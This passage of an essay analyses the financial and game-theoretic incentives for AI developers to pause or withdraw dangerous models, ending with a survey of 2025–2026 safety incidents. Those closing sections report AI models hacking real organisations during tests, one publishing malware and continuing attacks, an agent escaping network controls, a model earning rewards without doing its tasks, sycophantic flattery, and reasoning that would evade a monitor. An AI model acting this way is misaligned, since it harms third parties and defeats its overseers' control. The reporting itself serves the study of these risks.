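| 0 | $5.6 billion | $16.7 billion | $67.8 billion |
| 0.5 | $2.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $33.9 billion |
| 0.8 | $1.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 0.95 | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.4 billion |

A 90-day withdrawal could cost from under $1 billion to nearly $17 billion, depending on k. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion gives an R of about $40 billion, so a withdrawal of the same length would cost it about $2 billion at k = 0.8.

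Dina reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its recent revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Cutting off all of them would cost Anthropic $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year, more than it would lose by withdrawing its best model for three months at k = 0.8.

The value of k depends mostly on how much better the leading model is than the older one, and on how easily customers can switch to a rival's. It probably falls as a withdrawal continues, because rivals release new models and customers finish moving their software to them. Some customers won't come back. If k = 0.8 and half of the lost business never returns, Anthropic loses $6.8 billion a year after the model is back on sale, twice what it lost during the 90-day withdrawal.

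The one real case doesn't settle much. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published while they were still unavailable. Anthropic's revenue nonetheless rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, which might mean that k was high. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and such fast growth could hide a large loss.

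The formula leaves out what the developer could do with the idle chips. Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between customers and research, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how developers might fund safety work. A withdrawal would free some of that capacity for safety research or for training the next model. Gan also calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending went on things other than serving paying customers. Much of the money that such a developer has promised for chips is therefore an investment in future models, which it could still develop after taking a current model off sale.

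Closing the company would give up everything investors expect it ever to earn, whereas a withdrawal gives up some income for a time. Measured by Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, closing would cost about 500 times as much as the 90-day withdrawal at k = 0.8. It would also leave landlords and cloud companies trying to collect on hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts. People who say that a developer "can't afford to stop" often have the cost of closure in mind, even when they are discussing a withdrawal.

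The lost revenue may, however, be the smallest part of the cost of withdrawing a model. If investors took the withdrawal as a sign that Anthropic's future models would also be too dangerous to sell, and the company's share price fell by 10%, shareholders would lose $175 billion.

### Lawsuits, insurance and the cost of a disaster

Keeping a dangerous model on sale also has legal costs. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, and the company faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. Suits like these give a developer good reason to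 add safeguards for the public, but much less reason to worry about a model that only its own staff use.

Litigation may also make developers more careful about what they write down. Chakravorti points to Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A developer has a stronger reason to withdraw a model once it has recorded its belief that the model is dangerous, so it may prefer not to record that belief.

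Large customers have more immediate influence. Anthropic's top five brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing an average one would cost about $3.4 billion a year, roughly as much as the 90-day withdrawal. Anthropic could easily lose such an account if its model damaged the customer's business. But customers who need reliability also need the model to stay available, and a sudden withdrawal might be just as likely to drive them away. Anthropic also told investors that its conflict with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

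Insurance could in principle make developers pay every year for a remote danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how an insurer can inspect a company, charge more for risky conduct or refuse cover altogether. But policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, which matter most here. Anthropic warned that "no single insurer", and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout therefore wants the law to require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they jointly own, but concedes that insurance can also make the insured less careful. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, though it didn't fund the research.

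Without such a scheme, a developer's own assets limit what it can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. If Anthropic caused a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage, its shares would presumably collapse, so the victims would have to rely on its cash, and $249 billion would cover about 2.5% of their losses. The company has no financial reason to take the other 97.5% into account.

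Even so, the risk of losing the company can justify a withdrawal on financial grounds alone. Suppose the fault takes 90 days to fix, k = 0.8, and leaving the model in use carries a chance p of a disaster that wipes out the shareholders' $1.75 trillion. Withdrawing the model costs $3.3 billion, so it pays for itself once p exceeds about 0.2%. If the withdrawal also lowers the share price by 10%, the threshold rises to about 10%.

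By the same calculation, closing the company is never the better choice for shareholders. They would certainly lose their stake if it closed, but would lose it only with probability p if it carried on, so a purely financial investor would carry on even at p = 90%.

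## Why one developer hesitates to stop alone

A developer's rivals respond to what it does, so whether stopping makes sense depends partly on what it expects them to do. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, is the usual tool for this problem.

### Two developers and a shared disaster

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. If both pace, each earns 3, in arbitrary units. If only one races, it takes most of the market and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both race, they spend heavily just to keep up with each other, and each earns 2. The table gives A's earnings first, then B's.

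| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Developer A earns more by racing, whatever developer B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B paces itself, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 2, though each would have earned 3 if both had paced themselves. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to what developers' employees were describing in the summer of 2026.

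The table leaves out the danger, which is the whole reason for slowing down. Suppose that each developer that races has an independent 40% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The expected earnings become:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A races | 2.4, 0.6 | 0.72, 0.72 |

If B paces, A now does better to pace too. But if B races, A still does slightly better to race, because pacing would give up the market without removing the danger from B. Both developers pacing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both racing, because in each case neither can gain by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, the original dilemma remains when the chance of disaster per racer is below 25%. Above 50%, each developer paces whatever the other does. Between 25% and 50%, two developers that fully understand the danger can still end up racing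 because each expects the other to.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of such a race. In the model, teams compete to finish first and can gain speed by skimping on safety, and hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Each team decides only once, though, so none can slow down, see what the others do and speed up again.

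### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The chance of this disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows.

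A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Now take two firms that are tied exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. Each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth

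P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of the whole race as an effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when P ≥ R, so when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. This simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

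The right-hand side is the profit growth that the pair gives up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the danger it avoids.

Suppose g = 0.5, α − β = 0.04 and r = 0.05, with time in years. Pacing is then worth 1 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 33.3, and the threshold for the effective hazard is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. If the effective hazard is 1% a year, racing is worth 50, more than pacing, and no equilibrium keeps the pair pacing forever. If it is 3%, racing is worth 25, less than pacing.

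Once λ reaches 2%, the firms gain from pacing together, and pacing can last if both expect it. But racing also remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. This threshold is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone. When both firms slow, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows alone loses that growth without the relief. If α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, the higher threshold is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5% a year.

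| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 33.3 | 50.0 | Only racing |
| 3% a year | 33.3 | 25.0 | Either |
| 6% a year | 33.3 | 14.3 | Only pacing |

The range in which either can last is (1 − g)β wide, here three percentage points. It widens when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more, as it would if customers could easily switch between two similar models. Faster safety progress lowers both limits of the range.

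Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range. A firm with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up, but the rival never stops racing, so the two end up level and both racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit and is sure its rival won't slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh's results are less encouraging for a developer whose existing system is already dangerous. In their model, a pause leaves capability unchanged, so the hazard continues until the safety threshold rises to meet it. If the threshold is far below the system's capability, the leading firm would lose so much by waiting that it keeps racing, even under the strategy designed to produce pacing. A firm slightly past the threshold is therefore more likely to stop than one far past it, which is the opposite of what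 is desirable. Withdrawing a system might remove the danger much sooner, but firms in the model can't do this. The firms also ignore harm to others, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers can see one another's released models but not the models running inside other companies. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model as L, the time between developing a capability and deploying it where the rival can observe it.

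A firm can then break a pacing arrangement and run at full speed for a time L before anyone notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival can start racing in response, but it can't undo that lead.

In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, and assuming the hazard is constant above the threshold, the longest tolerable delay is almost 12 years at a hazard of 3% a year. At 2.1%, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile, it is about 13 months. So secrecy matters most when the danger only narrowly outweighs the profits from racing. Any delay also makes joint racing an equilibrium at every hazard level, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium.

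Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has good reason to let them in, since a promise to do so is worth little if nobody can check it.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a quantitative model of a race between three developers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe ruins all three. If there isn't one, finishing earlier gives a developer a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time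 if all three were level.

Racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would keep safety spending at 5% but cut the capability share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If all developers had to spend 25% on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1% under the common rule and 53.6% under racing, where developers would use part of the extra safety to go faster.

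The two outcomes differ so much because a racing developer will delay another month only if that removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. About nine-tenths of this threshold is due to the fear of losing the prize. Most of the rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds.

Gan also calculates that if one developer adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The other rows below follow from Gan's formulas, with each developer's expected payoff set to 1 when everyone races.

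| | Everyone races | One developer slows alone | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| That developer's chance of the prize, if no catastrophe | 33% | 1% | 33% |
| Its expected payoff | 1 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Each rival's expected payoff | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Restraint by one developer would cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, an enormous benefit to the world. But that developer gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize and a fifth of its expected payoff, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. All three would do far better under the common rule.

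In the model, closing one of three racing developers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, because each remaining developer has one fewer rival to beat. This reduces the danger slightly more than slowing to a crawl would. The result assumes that the closed company's chips and researchers don't go to the other two, but in practice they very likely would.

Gan doesn't present these scenarios as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% on research, then made the contest for the prize just strong enough to produce that figure. The model therefore shows what would follow if developers raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

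The calibration fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no strength of contest then makes 50% an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, below that limit, but those estimates don't refer to a race at full speed. Developers may still race when the calibration fails. If the period is shorter and the contest is as strong as before, they race even faster.

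In Gan's model, one other way to remove the incentive to race is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and incompletely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it wouldn't slow the race in this model.

### An experiment with 172 pairs

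Equilibria describe what well-informed, calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 172 pairs of people online to play a simplified race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level.

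A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither. (They added the 10% group later.)

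The maximum may have mattered so little partly because the rules attached little risk to a small amount of unsafe play. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who never does will win the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback. That player's expected total is about 99 points, compared with 59 each for two players who always choose Safe.

The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't registered in advance. The clearest was that people turned to Unsafe after their opponent had. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had played Unsafe.

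Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, but the evidence for this is weaker. The result is only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is in the opposite direction. The paper's title stresses this weaker finding. Both findings need testing on new participants.

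The experiment can't show how people behave when they share a catastrophe. A player's Unsafe choices put only that player's earnings at risk. Two Unsafe players also earned more per round than two Safe ones. If a setback had ruined both players, people might have held back to protect each other, or taken more risks because someone else would bear part of the loss. Every pair also faced the same competition, so the study can't compare them with people who develop a technology without a rival.

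### Insiders ask for a common brake

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

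They gave the same reason that appears in the models, writing that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. In early June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. The comparison omits that every developer can stop its own work, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since briefly held up some of their training. But developers can't make their rivals stop too.

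The signers were senior but made up a small minority of staff. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cited a rough count of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was notably absent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement was decent by 2024 standards but far too soft about the chance that AI destroys civilisation.

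People outside the companies also worry about racing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over a five-year horizon. Competitive dynamics were among the five risks rated most severe. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that they would cause catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as before. The study's threshold for catastrophic harm, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is well below the scale of the disasters in the race models.

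In September, Amodei went further than the petition, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must immediately start slowing the rate at which they improve their models because investing in safety was no longer enough. He wrote that Anthropic had tried for years to build carefully and still succeed commercially, but that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

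Critics noted that Anthropic would benefit from slowing the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was very worried but not worried enough to delay the offering. Amodei had compared monitoring by METR to the supervision of banks. Karpf objected that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote more bluntly that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, already expected accusations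 that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

The race models can't show whether Amodei is sincere. All three developers in Gan's model earn more than three times as much under a common rule, so a developer that feared a catastrophe and one that cared only about profit would both ask for it. Those developers start in equal positions, but in the real race, a rule that slowed everyone equally would also preserve the current order, which would benefit the leader most. Critics are right to look at the details of any proposal, especially whether it binds the leader and who enforces it, but a developer's self-interest doesn't make the underlying problem any less real.

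### Whether competition law stands in the way

Developers that can't risk slowing down alone might agree to slow down together. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, warned that such an agreement would raise problems under antitrust (competition) law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade.

According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal risk of a pause depends on whether developers agree to it together. A developer that pauses entirely on its own initiative runs little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. But if several developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test, they are agreeing to limit output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal without considering the companies' reasons.

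Developers might get round the antitrust problem by each signing separately with the same independent auditor and promising to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks this would still look like a joint restriction, but that the developers could at least argue for a fuller hearing in which a court weighs benefits against harms. A pause that the law requires doesn't violate antitrust law.

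Uncertainty about the law can discourage developers from making agreements that a court would allow. A federal promise of leniency would only partly help, since state attorneys general and private companies could still sue. Felstead therefore wants Congress or the regulators to define what developers may do together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to an exemption and call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Gan takes a middle position, suggesting that the law could distinguish agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices or output, though his model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

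Competition law hinders joint slowdowns, but it does not excuse a developer for keeping its own dangerous system in use, because withdrawing a product alone is legal. However, acting alone is also the kind of restraint that hurts a developer most.

### If America slows, will China overtake it?

Amodei once told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He suggested using export controls to build a lead and then spending part of it on safety, perhaps six months of a two-year lead. He later estimated that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six months would use up at least half of it.

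The simple subtraction may be too pessimistic, because a trailing country makes some of its progress by learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both numbers are again judgments by the AI Futures Project. For both to be right, the follower must get about 81% of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, and that help fades as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months.

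*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That makes a national slowdown less risky than the usual argument suggests, though still not safe for long.

An agreement between the two countries would remove more of the danger, but Gan finds that it becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so either could catch up or break away faster if it cheated. If a follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier when the pause begins, it would need less than six after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement. The exact durations depend on the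 payoffs assumed for each government.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. China would then be the rival that might keep racing, and American restraint would be easier to sustain if each side could see what the other was doing.

For a single developer, however, China is rarely the nearest competitor. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably replace it before a Chinese company did. The argument about competition with China therefore applies mainly to rules that would slow all American developers at once. It is also about the pace of research, which a developer can maintain while taking a dangerous product off sale. Fear of China is a stronger reason for a developer to keep using its best model to build the next one, and for the American government and armed forces to keep using AI.

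## What developers have done when their systems proved dangerous

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reversed, withheld, paused or delayed some part of their work for safety reasons about a dozen times. No law required most of these steps, and some were expensive. If the incentive argument is right, the companies should have been fairly quick to stop work that customers never saw and slow to withdraw products people were paying for.

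| Case | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Who decided | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery of users | The update, permanently | The previous version | OpenAI | Small |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at hacking | General release; a similar model with safeguards came two months later | Use by partners and staff | Anthropic | Two months of public sales |
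| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported way round the safeguards | All customer access, 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models | US government | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's research, July and August 2026 | The Hugging Face hack; a new model's hacking skill | Many research runs; some training for two weeks | Products on sale | OpenAI | "Great cost and delays" |
| Anthropic's research, July and August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Hacking tests; riskier training for several weeks | Products on sale | Anthropic | Not disclosed |
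| OpenAI's research, September 2026 | A model got past its network limits | Training and testing of the newest models, 11 days | ChatGPT and the API | OpenAI | One abandoned training run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed safety and honesty tests | The October launch | Older models | OpenAI | One launch |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining, at least six weeks | All current models | Anthropic | Part of its lead over rivals |

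### A model that users wanted back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged people in their anger and doubts. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It later admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the update felt slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because test scores and trial users' ratings were good. OpenAI called this the wrong decision.

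OpenAI reversed the update easily, since the older version was ready and few people missed the new one, but removing the whole model proved much harder. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT to simplify its product range, not for safety reasons. Users protested, some because they had come to treat the model as a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers.

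Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI added parental controls and other safeguards but left the model available. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then the model was nearly two years old and well behind the best models available.

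### Restricted releases and one recall

Anthropic withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public sale for about two months, until it had a version with filters against hacking. Hart (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only* that OpenAI similarly planned to give GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to a select group first and not to the general public. Neither company had to take a model away from existing customers.

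A developer has cut off all customers from a leading model only once, and it did so because of a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to The Next Web (2026).

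Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had described only a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and this method had exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

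The government let selected public bodies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Even this recall was not a complete withdrawal, because the order had never covered Anthropic's American staff. The recall shows that a developer can switch off its best models within hours, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving one on sale.

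### Break-ins during safety tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of data. They often run these tests with the public product's protective filters switched off, to learn the most the model can do. In 2026, several models went beyond the practice computers and into real organisations' systems.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July to get the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it had never meant to release. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access. This withdrawal was about as thorough as possible, but the prototype had no customers. OpenAI announced nothing comparable for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it invited security teams to apply for access to its models for defensive work.

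Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up at Irregular, a testing partner, had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test records that its first search had missed. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the internet through a similar error at Irregular.

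Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also hacked other companies, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Mythos 5 behaved worst among Anthropic's models, publishing malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. At first, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test set-up, since Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic changed its view in September, after it reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real and found that the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos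 5.1.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, but found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also calculated that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which is a reasonable argument for leaving Fable 5 on sale.

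The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which selected partners use without those filters. A month after it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for these partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), and the partners still had the model. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model described the targets as simulated in its reasoning.

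### Research on hold, products on sale

The incidents led both companies to stop a good deal of internal work. Right after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them one kind at a time. On 7 August, it concluded that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework.

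OpenAI announced a further slowdown on 18 August. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on its latest models for two weeks, and the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said it wouldn't pass this cost on to customers.

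GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after OpenAI had identified the possible danger. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the model was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. It did so because it was short of computing power. At the time, Altman was telling staff that rival developers might agree on a voluntary safety pause.

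OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, when an agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI abandoned the training run and paused training, testing and tool use for its newest models until 1 October, but kept ChatGPT and the API running.

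In November, OpenAI published new rules for this kind of work. Training now takes place offline, and the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This improves its ability to stop a system quickly, though the limit covers research work and not the products that customers use.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. That spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July discoveries, it stopped its hacking tests and paused higher-risk training exercises for several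 weeks.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that it had halted its hacking tests, but it didn't reveal the training pause until 31 August. Earlier in August, The Next Web had reported that the company saw no need to slow down. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step. But he complained of "ad hoc decisions" and wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

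These interruptions are evidence against the simplest form of the incentive argument, that a developer will never give up speed or money for safety. Moving 150 engineers off product work is expensive. But a model that escapes from a research network can damage its developer or expose the developer's secrets, so each company was itself at risk. Premise 3, that most of the harm falls on others, was therefore weaker here than it would be in a catastrophe. The companies also avoided the most expensive step, which would have been to withdraw a model that customers were using.

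### Six weeks of delay for two or three days

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the strongest case of voluntary restraint, because no accident forced the company to act. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). These changes did not affect the models already on sale.

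Amodei said the company had many times given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. The withholding of Mythos Preview supports his claim about revenue, and the training delay supports his claim about the lead, but the company did not remove a product in either case.

Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can find better methods and then train a better model in January.

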